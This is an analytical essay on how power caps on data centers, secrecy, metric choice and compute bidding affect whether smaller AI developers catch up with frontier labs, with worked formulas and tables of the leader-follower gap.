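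That shortage came from a surge in demand and from expensive memory that delayed new servers, not from a power cap. It had eased by late 2026, when The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* suggested that some startups had rented too many. New data centers can end an ordinary shortage, but a strict power cap would keep them from opening, so prices would stay high until demand weakened.

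### Secrecy and leaks

A company that can no longer outbuild its rivals has more to lose by publishing its methods. On this view, a cap would make frontier developers more secretive, and followers would lose access to the ideas they depend on.

Frontier developers have become more secretive even without a cap. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Stanford HAI reports that the most capable systems are now the least transparent. According to the newsletter Analytics Drift's summary of Stanford's figures, 80 of the 95 most notable models of 2025 came without training code, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on disclosure, fell from 58 to 40 in a year. In June 2026 The Information reported that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, was encouraging academics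 to publish more open research because frontier companies were publishing less. This evidence is indirect, since a company can hide a model's size and still publish a useful training method.

How long a method stays secret depends partly on the kind of method. In the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that a simple idea leaks more easily than a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code, and that a subtle training trick may leave no sign outsiders could detect. Companies can slow leaks by dividing knowledge so that few employees know a whole method. The strictest protections in the report include isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication. These would also hinder research, so a company that relied on them might progress more slowly.

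People take methods with them when they change jobs, and Pilz and colleagues think efficiency improvements now spread mainly this way. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, describes several recent legal disputes in which companies accused departing employees of taking trade secrets to a competitor. These are allegations, and they do not show how often methods spread this way or whether the methods reach small developers.

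In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), a post on the blog of the safety organization Redwood Research, Buck and Anders guess that joining a frontier company would be worth about as much to a well-connected outside researcher as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Their guess covers all information useful for AI safety, and they consider training methods the least important part of it. Some secrets lasted longer than 2.5 months. OpenAI kept o1 secret for about ten months, and staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which relate a model's best size to its training data, before Google DeepMind published them.

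The effect of such delays on a follower is easy to calculate. If every new method reaches the follower d years late, its wait to match the leader's present level grows by

d × ln g_alg / ln g

With algorithmic efficiency growing 3-fold a year and effective compute 4.2-fold, each month of secrecy adds about three weeks to a follower's wait. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute waits 3.2 years without secrecy. A 2.5-month delay adds about two months to that and a ten-month delay adds almost eight, so temporary secrecy matters much less than the difference in hardware. Permanent secrecy would matter more. If half of the annual algorithmic gain (on a logarithmic scale) never reached the follower, the wait would be 5.2 years, and the leader's advantage would keep growing.

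Besides leaks, followers can draw on the work of open-weight developers, which publish many of their methods in detail, as DeepSeek did in its technical report on V3. Buck and Anders note that outsiders can learn much from open-weight models about how developers train with reinforcement learning, although the developers keep some things private, such as their mix of training data. As long as open-weight developers keep publishing, followers can improve even if frontier developers disclose nothing. Buck and Anders also take the small gap between open and closed models as a sign that frontier companies have few important secrets. But they add that open-weight developers probably trained on other models' outputs, so their methods may be further behind than their models' abilities suggest.

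Frontier developers can also use the efficiency methods that others publish. Epoch AI expects DeepSeek-V3's main innovations to improve performance even at unprecedented scales, so a leader could combine them with its own unpublished methods and far more chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly argue that stolen methods are worth little to anyone without the compute, data and engineers to use them. Open publication narrows the gap most when it spreads a method that the leaders already use privately, because then only the followers gain.

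## The view that the answer depends on the capability

The case for convergence and the case for a lasting lead can both be right, because they may concern different capabilities. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible in each batch. No agent can get more than 100% of the code right, so over the years this engineer sees less and less difference between the most expensive model and a cheap one. The other wants to hand over the longest project the agent has a reasonable chance of finishing. Projects can always get longer, so this engineer keeps noticing the benefit of extra compute.

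Both engineers may be using the same pair of models. Whether followers catch up therefore depends partly on how people value a capability.

### Meek and mighty metrics

Fogelson and colleagues treat a metric as a curve, P(C), that gives a model's performance at each level of effective training compute, C. The curve is smooth and never falls, since a developer can discard a new model that does worse than the old one. Shared efficiency gains multiply the follower's effective compute by a every year. The leader also spends more each year, so its effective compute grows by a larger factor, b. If both start at C₀, the gap after t years is

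gap(t) = P(bᵗ × C₀) − P(aᵗ × C₀)

A metric is "meek" if this gap goes to zero in the long run for every C₀ and every b > a > 1. Otherwise it is "mighty", and the gap may grow forever or settle at a constant.

Every metric with an upper bound is meek. As both developers' compute grows without limit, their scores approach the same least upper bound, M, so the gap between them approaches zero. The leader's only advantage is getting close to M sooner. The meek-models result for loss, described earlier, is a special case.

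A metric without an upper bound can also be meek, but only if it grows extremely slowly. The condition is

P(C) / log log C → 0 as C → ∞

The theorem requires that the slope of P against log log C eventually only rises or only falls, which excludes curves that alternate forever between plateaus and jumps. To see where the double logarithm comes from, take P(C) = log log C. The logarithm of the leader's compute is t × log b + log C₀, and the follower's is t × log a + log C₀. Taking logarithms again and subtracting gives

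gap(t) = log[(t × log b + log C₀) / (t × log a + log C₀)] → log(log b / log a)

On a log log C curve, the gap settles at about 0.66 with the growth rates from the meek-models example (14-fold and 3.9-fold a year). The gap closes if the curve rises more slowly, such as the square root of log log C. If the curve rises faster, such as log C, the gap is t × (log b − log a) and widens every year.

Hardly any useful measure rises as slowly as log log C, which is about 4.1 at 10²⁶ FLOP and would reach 5.1 only at about 10⁷¹ FLOP. So in practice, the question is nearly always whether the metric has a ceiling.

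### One ability on two scales

Most benchmarks run from 0 to 100%, so they are meek. But the same results look different as orders of magnitude of error, the "nines" in 99.9%. Suppose a model must produce T correct tokens in a row, each independent of the others, and its loss above the floor is L = A × C^(−α). It succeeds with probability e^(−L × T), so its error rate, ε, is roughly L × T when errors are rare. Taking logarithms gives

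log(1/ε) ≈ α × log C − log(A × T)

This quantity rises with log C and has no ceiling, which makes it mighty. With α at 0.155, as before, halving the error rate takes about 90 times the compute. If both developers start with a 10% error rate, the formula gives:

| Years | Follower's error rate | Leader's error rate | Gap in accuracy | Follower's errors per leader's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0 | 1 |
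| 3.3 | 5.0% | 2.6% | 2.4 points | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 0.17% | 1.0 point | 7 |
| 20 | 0.14% | 0.003% | 0.14 points | 52 |

In year ten, a student with one question would hardly notice the difference between the leader's model and the follower's, but a bank that used each model for a million transactions would get about 1,700 errors from the leader's and about 12,000 from the follower's.

Real scores show a similar contrast. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single open-ended capability scale. GPT-4, from March 2023, is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. On WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, the fitted curve puts them at 83% and 93%. When Ho and colleagues convert the scale into the length of task a model can complete, the same difference becomes a 48-fold increase. However, a single score misses differences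 between skills. Claude models did better on a coding test than their place on the scale predicts, and worse on one that used images.

Games offer a second pair of measures. In the Bradley-Terry model, a player with strength γ₁ has an expected score of γ₁ / (γ₁ + γ₂) against a player with strength γ₂, counting a draw as half a win. The Elo rating is the same strength on a logarithmic scale, 400 × log₁₀ γ. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained agents to play Connect Four and Pentago against themselves and found that strength grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.55. Strength grew faster with compute in Hex. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, found that a Hex agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time.

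A win rate against a fixed opponent cannot exceed 100%, so the gap between two systems' win rates eventually shrinks as both improve. The gap in their playing strength can persist as long as there is room to play better. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives the chess engine Stockfish 8 a rating of about 3,400 under tournament conditions and about 3,000 on the computing power of a 1997 PC. By the Elo formula, the two versions would score 97% and 76% against a human rated 2,800, roughly the level of a world champion. If both gained another 400 points, they would score 99.7% and 97%. The gap in their scores against the human would shrink from 21 percentage points to 3, but the stronger version would still score 91% against the weaker one.

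Strength can have a ceiling too. In the small games studied by Jones and by Neumann and Gros, ratings stopped rising as the agents approached perfect play. A single rating can also mislead. *CHSM8* (2026), which presents a chess model that follows instructions about style, reports that a version of the model rated 1,890 against Stockfish beat rivals rated 2,001 and 2,021.

Task length has the most direct bearing on AI agents. For METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluation group estimates how long a human expert needs for each task and fits a curve to the model's chance of success at each length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show how small gains in accuracy can produce large gains in length. If a model gets each step right with probability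 p and cannot correct mistakes, the longest task it completes with probability s has about

ln s / ln p

steps. At 50% success, that gives:

| Accuracy per step | Success on a ten-step task | Longest task at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 6,931 steps |

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of constant accuracy and found that it is a simplification. They gave models a list of words with numbers attached, told them which word to look up at each turn, and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but the larger ones lasted many more turns. Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Models that reason before answering did not have this problem, and GPT-5 executed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

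Whitfill and colleagues model the time horizon as a power of effective compute, which would make the relationship a straight line on logarithmic axes. They checked this on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within each family and benchmark, although the line flattened somewhat at the top.

Fogelson and colleagues compare the time horizon with success on tasks of fixed length. Their leader and follower both start at the level of GPT-4 in March 2023. The leader's horizon doubles every seven months, and the follower moves along the same path at about 55% of the speed. Their formulas give:

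| Years | Leader's horizon | Follower's horizon | Leader's success on a one-hour task | Follower's success on a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 6.3 hours | 58 minutes | 83% | 49% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | almost 100% | 97% |

By year ten the follower has nearly caught up on one-hour tasks, while the leader's horizon is more than 200 times as long. These are stylized estimates, and nobody can yet check the later rows. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that such capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

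Measuring the gap in time horizons has its own problems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that different treatments of the human task times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The evidence is therefore stronger for the gap's growth than for its size in hours.

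Performance also depends on how much compute a model uses for each answer, though returns to this inference compute seem to diminish sooner than returns to training compute. Fogelson and colleagues note that time horizons have shown sharply diminishing returns to inference compute so far, so a metric can respond strongly to extra training compute but weakly to extra inference compute. Followers can still substitute inference compute for training compute up to a point. In the board game Hex, Jones found that an agent trained with a tenth of its rival's compute could match it by using about 15 times as much compute per move.

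### Thresholds, open-ended harms and contests

For some dangerous capabilities, most of the harm becomes possible once a model crosses a fixed threshold. Fogelson and colleagues give the examples of reliably helping someone reproduce a software vulnerability and guiding a novice through key steps toward a biological or chemical weapon. As in the earlier calculations, the date when a follower reaches the threshold depends on its own effective compute and how fast that grows, not on the leader's growth. The leader may have a far better model by then, but the follower's model is still just as able to help with the weapon.

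The number of actors who eventually have access matters most in such cases. Suppose each actor with the capability has a 0.1% chance of misusing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one misuse a year is then about 0.5% with five frontier developers and about 99% with 5,000 actors.

Other harms have no obvious ceiling. An attacker with more capable models may be able to attack more targets or exploit a flaw faster. A harm may also have no limit on its size even when its frequency is bounded. Fogelson and colleagues consider a model that misbehaves in a fraction ε of cases, with the damage per case growing by a factor r each year as models become more powerful. The expected harm after t years is ε × rᵗ. If ε falls 19% a year, as the follower's error rate does in the example above, expected harm still rises whenever the damage per case grows by more than about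 24% a year.

In a zero-sum contest, as described earlier, only relative performance matters. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, the leader wins it every year, however small its advantage becomes. Such "positional" rewards fall outside the theorems because they depend on two developers' capabilities at once. When chance plays a part, the game results give some idea of what to expect. There the leader's expected score is

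1 / (1 + (C_follower / C_leader)^α)

and only the ratio of compute matters. With the exponent of 0.55 from Connect Four and a leader whose spending grows 3.57-fold a year, the leader's score against an initially equal follower rises to 80% after two years and 97% after five. Both players improve the whole time.

Computer security has elements of all these cases. Knowing how to exploit a particular old flaw is a threshold capability, but getting past defenders who adapt is positional. Attack and defense may also depend on different skills, since finding flaws differs from writing patches or detecting intruders. Fogelson and colleagues say their framework can help predict whether such knowledge will spread, but not whether its spread favors attackers or defenders.

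### The years before convergence

The theorems describe the long run, but a gap can grow large before it closes. In the time-horizon example, the gap in success on one-hour tasks peaks at 34 percentage points after about three and a half years. On four-hour tasks it peaks at 47 points after nearly five years. Every task of fixed length is meek, meaning the gap on it eventually closes, but longer tasks keep coming within the leader's reach, so the leader always has a large advantage on some tasks.

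Convergence also depends on how compute grows. Fogelson and colleagues prove that a metric that is meek under exponential growth (aᵗ) is also meek when compute grows as a power of time (tᵃ). The proof replaces t with its logarithm, so convergence takes far longer. A gap that takes 10 years to close when compute grows eᵃ-fold a year would take about 22,000 (e¹⁰) years when compute grows as tᵃ. Fogelson and colleagues warn that the results could differ if compute grows even more slowly, especially for unbounded metrics.

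### When the leader's hardware stops growing

A strict power cap breaks an assumption of the theorems, namely that the leader's compute grows faster than the follower's. The results below are an inference from the definitions of Fogelson and colleagues, who do not analyze this case. Suppose the capped leader can only replace old chips with more efficient ones, and the follower gets the same gains in hardware and algorithms. The leader then keeps a constant multiple, R, of the follower's effective compute, and the gap becomes

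gap(t) = P(R × aᵗ × C₀) − P(aᵗ × C₀)

On a logarithmic scale the two developers stay the same distance apart, log R, while without a cap the distance grows every year. This changes the outcome for several kinds of metric:

| Metric | Gap if the leader keeps expanding | Gap under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, such as a test score | Closes | Closes |
| log log C | Settles at a constant | Closes |
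| log C, such as Elo or nines of reliability | Grows steadily | Stays constant |
| A power of C, such as task length | Grows exponentially | Still grows exponentially, but the ratio stays constant |

The dividing line between metrics that converge and those that don't rises from log log C to log C. An unbounded metric now converges if it flattens out when plotted against log C, and few of the measures discussed here do.

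As long as the leader has 100 times the follower's compute, the follower's model makes about twice as many errors as the leader's, and the leader can expect to score 93% against the follower in a game like Connect Four. Using the growth rates in the time-horizon example, the leader's model completes tasks about nine times as long. It can handle nine-hour tasks when the follower's model can handle one-hour tasks, and tasks of more than 90 hours when the follower's reaches ten.

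A power cap therefore matters most for open-ended and contested capabilities, where the leader's relative advantage would otherwise keep growing. Even there, it only keeps the ratio between leader and follower constant, so the follower does not catch up. A cap alone does not change when the follower reaches a threshold capability.

These results hold only if the gains are shared and equal. If new methods work better at larger scale, or leaders keep some to themselves, the leader's effective compute grows faster than the follower's and the original theorems apply. If the follower keeps adding hardware, R shrinks.

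A harsher case is one in which chips stop improving too, so that everyone's physical compute is flat. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic efficiency, A, then depends on a constant amount of experimental compute, E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. With E constant, A eventually grows as t^(1/β). Followers would still approach the ceiling of any bounded metric, but very slowly. The follower would reach the leader's year-t level in about year t × R^β, so the lag would grow over time.

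## Who gets the electricity when it is scarce

A power cap freezes the ratio between leader and follower only if it stops the leader from getting more electricity. A large developer that can buy power from other users, or build where the cap does not apply, can keep growing. The outcome therefore depends on the kind of cap. The limits in force in late 2026 cover only some places and projects.

### How close the United States is to a cap

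The largest data centers are still growing fast. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, first in November 2026. Its computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average, although such estimates can be off by a factor of 1.4. If the largest site's capacity kept doubling every ten months, it would pass 3,500 megawatts in spring 2028. The largest site Epoch AI expects by then, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, would have 2,263 megawatts. Growth may therefore soon slow, though Epoch AI counts only projects that have broken ground.

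Opposition to data centers has also grown quickly. The newsletter Interconnected was tracking 55 local moratoriums (temporary bans on new data centers) in April 2026 and 183 by August. In July, New York became the first state to impose one. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and 40 of the results went against development (Ballotpedia figures, cited in Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). The new governors of Ohio, Georgia, Michigan, New Mexico and Texas had all campaigned on stopping or pausing construction.

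The most widely quoted number after the election was 40%, the approximate share of planned US data center capacity in states whose newly elected governors have promised to stop or pause construction. It comes from the market intelligence company Cleanview and appears in Stock and Thornton (2026), *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity...*. Huxiu's *当美国无法建设数据中心，会对AI产生怎样的冲击* (2026), a Chinese article on how AI would be affected if the United States could not build data centers, gives Cleanview's underlying total as 158.6 gigawatts, including 88.4 in Texas. Many of these projects will never be built. Developers have asked the Texas grid operator to connect about 474 gigawatts, roughly five times the grid's peak demand.

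In October, Tom's Hardware reported a much smaller number in *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, based on a project-by-project analysis by Maya Barkin of SemiAnalysis. About 21 gigawatts of planned capacity lay in areas with moratoriums, but Barkin expected delays to only 2.3 gigawatts because most bans didn't cover the relevant site, permit or period. SemiAnalysis expected 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027. Cleanview's figure covers everything planned in states that might act, while Barkin's covers the likely effect of local bans already in place, so the two are compatible. Barkin's figure also leaves out the statewide permit pause in Texas.

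Press reports have exaggerated delays before. In June, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, traced that claim to a Bloomberg article about American dependence on Chinese electrical parts. Bloomberg had not led with the claim, but other outlets made it a headline within days. Cancellations are real, however, and Huxiu cites a count of at least 21 large projects canceled between July and early November, compared with 23 in all of 2025.

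The best estimate of what comes next is in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), which SemiAnalysis published two days before the election. About three-quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts due in the top 20 states in 2027 was already under construction. SemiAnalysis forecast another 62.2 gigawatts nationwide for 2028, most of it not yet started and almost 30% in Texas. It considered a long freeze on Texas permits the biggest risk to that forecast.

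Governor Greg Abbott froze state environmental permits for data centers in September, but Texas had resumed issuing them by November 16, after he lost the election. The state may freeze them again, because Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on January 19, wants a moratorium until the legislature passes protections for residents. Laws passed in the spring session would generally take effect in September 2027, so a new freeze could last for months.

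Developers can avoid waiting for the grid by generating their own electricity. SemiAnalysis tracks 75 gigawatts of firm equipment orders for on-site power at AI data centers, though it expects only about 3 gigawatts of US computing capacity to be running on it by the end of 2026. Gas turbines need air permits, so the Texas freeze blocked this option too. As of December 2026 there is no national cap, and most of the capacity due in 2027 will probably come online. Several large states could have a cap on new sites in 2028.

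### Bidding for a fixed total

Frontier developers could keep growing for a while even if total capacity stopped growing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Adding xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta probably still leaves the total below half. The rest runs things like recommendation systems, image generators, smaller developers' models and open-weight models. These are rough estimates, partly because nobody outside the industry knows how many of the chips sold were already running.

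Under a cap on the total, a leader can expand only if someone else gives up power. Suppose the world's AI data centers stay at 30 gigawatts, about their capacity in late 2025. A leader has 3 gigawatts and a follower has 30 megawatts. If the leader outbids other users, and all of them lose power in the same proportion, the follower's position changes as follows:

| Leader's power | Everyone else's power | Follower's power | Leader's advantage | Follower's wait to match the leader |
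|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GW | 27 GW | 30 MW | 100-fold | 3.2 years |
| 6 GW | 24 GW | 27 MW | 225-fold | 3.8 years |
| 12 GW | 18 GW | 20 MW | 600-fold | 4.5 years |

The wait is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's level in that row, calculated with the earlier formula and the 4.2-fold annual efficiency gain. In the last row, the follower is also delayed in absolute terms, because with a third less power it reaches any fixed capability about three and a half months later than it otherwise would. A cap on total power can therefore slow proliferation and also widen the gap between leader and follower.

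Actual losses would not be proportional, because the users who value compute least would sell first. A well-funded follower needs so little power that it could outbid many of them, but a university paying from a fixed grant would be worse off.

Compute already moves toward the companies with the most revenue. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. Colossus 1 alone has the capacity of about 300,000 H100s, nearly half of what Epoch AI estimates xAI was using at the end of 2025. The deal moved compute from one frontier developer to another, so bidding for compute can also leave fewer developers at the frontier.

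Leaders could not grow this way for long if total power were fixed. In an Epoch AI example without a cap, two leaders start with 20% of the world's compute, grow 33% faster than the world total, and hold about 80% after five years. Under a fixed total, the same leaders would need all the power within a year and a half if they tripled theirs each year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025. They would have to slow down well before then, and would afterwards be in much the same position as the capped leader in the earlier examples.

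### Four kinds of cap

A limit on the size of a single site mainly affects the largest training runs. Epoch AI and EPRI forecast that the biggest runs in 2030 will draw 4–16 gigawatts if trends continue, and runs that large are the hardest to spread across many buildings. Huxiu notes, however, that Google trained its Gemini models on clusters in several locations and that Microsoft has linked sites in Wisconsin and Georgia. Google's DiLoCo method can train a model across distant sites over ordinary network connections, but its developers describe it as a supplement to giant clusters, and a 2026 simulation found that delays between sites leave many chips idle. A site limit would therefore make a leader's training somewhat less efficient without limiting its total compute, and it would not affect the follower.

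Under a national cap, companies can still build data centers abroad. The Stargate project in the United Arab Emirates, which the local company G42 owns and OpenAI uses, should have the capacity of about two million H100s by the start of 2028, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025 was about 1.7 million. Building abroad takes money, foreign partners and often government approval, which large companies can get more easily than small ones. A small developer can still rent from a foreign data center, but it has to compete with the American companies that have moved there.

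A worldwide cap would remove that option and leave only the bidding described above. This would be the worst case for a follower that rents, unless governments reserved some power for small users.

The pauses American states have adopted mostly restrict new sites. According to the law firm Linklaters, New York's order is a one-year suspension of state environmental permits for new data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. A company with a running data center keeps its power and can install better chips, while a new competitor cannot build a data center of similar size. Developers with projects in progress are asking courts for the same protection. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* describes one in North Carolina that spent more than $11 million on a planned 750-megawatt site and argues that its zoning permit gives it a right to build despite the county's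 moratorium.

The 50-megawatt threshold exempts small developers, though. The follower in the earlier example could triple its power every year for three years and still be below it. New York's rule protects incumbents from companies that want to become frontier developers, but it does little to stop followers well below the threshold.

A freeze on new sites would also take years to limit total capacity. In the scenario in Huxiu's article, the United States finishes every data center under construction and never starts another. Capacity would still grow to 2–2.5 times today's level by about 2028, then stop. After that, by the article's estimate, frontier developers' effective compute would grow about 6-fold a year instead of 12- to 15-fold. The 6-fold figure is probably too high because it assumes that energy efficiency doubles each year. The article calculates that doubling by dividing growth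 in training compute by growth in power, but EPRI's breakdown shows that part of the result comes from longer training runs rather than better efficiency. The 4.2-fold rate used earlier is therefore more realistic.

Such a freeze would affect some leading AI companies more than others. OpenAI has planned most of its American Stargate capacity in Texas, New Mexico and Ohio, where the incoming governors want pauses. Meta's Hyperion project is in Louisiana, which this round of restrictions does not cover.

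### China's electricity and its chips

An American cap would seem to favor China, which has far more electricity. China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, according to *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026). China aims to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2030, more than the European Union has installed. After touring China's AI hubs in 2025, the technology analyst Rui Ma wrote on X that people there treated energy as a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI has warned the US government of an "electron gap".

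But a data center also needs chips, and China is short of good ones. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has only 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. In Epoch AI's 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers, the United States had about 75% of the computing power and China 15%. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that this shortage outweighs China's advantages in talent and infrastructure, because the best chips come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which depends on equipment from the United States and its allies. The project wrote this to defend its own forecast, but the data center figures support the argument.

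Chinese developers are mostly short of chips rather than electricity, so spare power adds little to their compute directly. However, it lets them use chips that do less work per joule, which would be impractical for an American company short of power. A US cap would give China more compute only if it led to China getting more chips, either from domestic factories or through looser export controls. Without those chips, Chinese developers would narrow the gap only because progress at the American frontier had slowed.

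Other countries with spare electricity and access to Nvidia's chips stand to gain more directly. American developers would probably use much of the capacity built there, as OpenAI plans to do in the Emirates.

### Training a new model or serving customers

A developer with a fixed power supply also has to divide it between answering customers' requests and training its next model.

Estimates of the current split between training and inference vary. Huxiu cites a Deloitte forecast that inference would take about two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026, up from a third in 2023. According to TBPN Digest's secondhand summary, *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026), a SemiAnalysis analyst said in January 2026 that training still used most AI power and was growing about as fast as inference. The two estimates may cover different companies, and frontier developers train more than most businesses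 do. SemiAnalysis estimated that inference took only 29% of OpenAI and Anthropic's compute in early 2024.

Whether serving customers squeezes out training depends on two rates. If use grows faster than the energy per token falls, inference needs more power every year. Take a developer with 300 megawatts, half for each purpose, and suppose that use grows 4-fold a year while energy per token falls 3-fold:

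| Year | Power for customers | Power for training | Effective training compute (year 0 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 MW | 150 MW | 1 |
| 1 | 200 MW | 100 MW | 2.8 |
| 2 | 267 MW | 33 MW | 3.9 |

With an even split throughout, effective training compute would have grown almost 18-fold over the two years. This developer would therefore lose most of its progress by serving every customer, and a follower that trains models but has few users would catch up quickly.

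The squeeze may not happen. Goldman Sachs expects total token use to grow 24-fold between 2026 and 2030, or about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, with the same efficiency gains, inference would need about a quarter less power each year, and training could use the power this frees. Agents could make token use grow faster, since Gartner finds that they use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chat.

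A developer that puts training ahead of serving customers will lose some of them, perhaps to open-weight models running elsewhere, along with revenue it needs to outbid others for power. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI sees such growth as the reason the two leading companies can claim a larger share of the world's compute. A leader with rich backers could forgo that income for a year or two to finish a better model, but one that depends on its customers would have to keep serving them, even if that delayed its next model.

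## Whether scarce electricity speeds up efficiency research

A developer without enough electricity to both serve its customers and train its next model can look for ways to do more with the same supply. If a cap pushed the whole industry to look harder, efficiency would improve faster, and followers who learned the new methods would reach a given capability sooner. In the earlier example, doubling the annual algorithmic gain from 3-fold to 6-fold cut a follower's wait from 3.2 years to 2.2. But a cap also leaves researchers with less compute for finding better methods.

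### Why scarcity might steer invention

The economist John Hicks proposed in 1932 that when an input gets more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it, which economists call induced innovation. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes two opposing effects. The price effect encourages inventions that get more out of a scarce input. The market size effect favors abundant inputs, because an invention is worth more when there is more of the input to use it with. Which effect is stronger depends on how easily one input can replace another. Chips cannot run without electricity, so the price effect should be stronger, and a power cap should turn research toward saving power.

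Even if scarce electricity shifts research toward efficiency, the total amount of research could still fall. Acemoglu, in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, finds that a shortage of workers encourages technological progress if better technology makes an extra worker less valuable, and discourages it if the reverse is true.

The result of the same test for compute depends on how a developer values performance. Suppose one developer has a quarter of another's compute, and both double their algorithmic efficiency. The doubling removes about 10% of each developer's loss above the floor (with α at 0.155, as before). If they value lower loss, the smaller developer gains more because it starts with 24% more of that loss, so scarcity encourages research. If instead their revenue grows with the square root of effective compute, the doubling raises it by 41% for both. The smaller developer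 starts with half the revenue and so gains half as much, which means scarcity discourages research. A cap may therefore encourage algorithmic research least where extra capability keeps adding value.

A more optimistic view is the Porter hypothesis, named after the business scholar Michael Porter, which holds that well-designed regulation can lead companies to savings they had overlooked, sometimes large enough to cover the cost of complying. The evidence is mixed. *Energy, the Environment, and Technological Change* (Popp, Newell and Jaffe, 2010) describes a study that found US industries did more research when they spent more on pollution control, but did not take out more patents. AI developers already spend billions of dollars a year on compute, so they have probably overlooked fewer savings than most companies.

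### What the energy crises did to patents

The oil shocks of the 1970s made it possible to test Hicks's idea. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (2002) used US patents from 1970 to 1994 to study 11 energy technologies, such as solar power, fuel cells and the reuse of waste heat. Popp dated each patent by its application, which usually comes soon after the research. The study measured each technology's share of all successful domestic applications, so that a general rise in patenting would not look like a response to energy prices. It also used citations to estimate how useful the existing patents in each field were to later inventors.

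Inventors respond to the price they expect, which Popp (2003), in *Lessons From Patents*, describes as a weighted sum of past prices:

expected price = P₀ + λ × P₁ + λ² × P₂ + …

P₀ is this year's price, P₁ is last year's, and so on. The estimate of λ is 0.829, and the long-run elasticity of patenting with respect to energy prices is 0.354. If energy prices double, the share of patents in these technologies eventually rises by about 28% (2^0.354 = 1.28). About 61% of that effect occurs within five years (1 − 0.829⁵). Some fields reacted much faster. Solar energy patents rose from 10 in 1972 to 218 in 1975.

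The burst was short. Solar patents peaked at 367 in 1977 and had fallen to 208 by 1981, the year energy prices peaked. Popp attributes the early decline to diminishing returns, since improvements became harder to find as discoveries accumulated. Popp (1999), in a draft of *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, also suggests that part of the first wave consisted of existing ideas that inventors took "off the shelf" once high prices made them worth selling. A power cap could similarly lead AI developers to quickly adopt known methods they had not bothered with, after which progress would slow again.

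Efficiency also improves without a shock. Popp and colleagues describe a study of home appliances sold between 1958 and 1993 that found much of the improvement came simply with time. But if energy prices had stayed at their 1973 level, air conditioners and gas water heaters would have been a quarter to a half less efficient in 1993.

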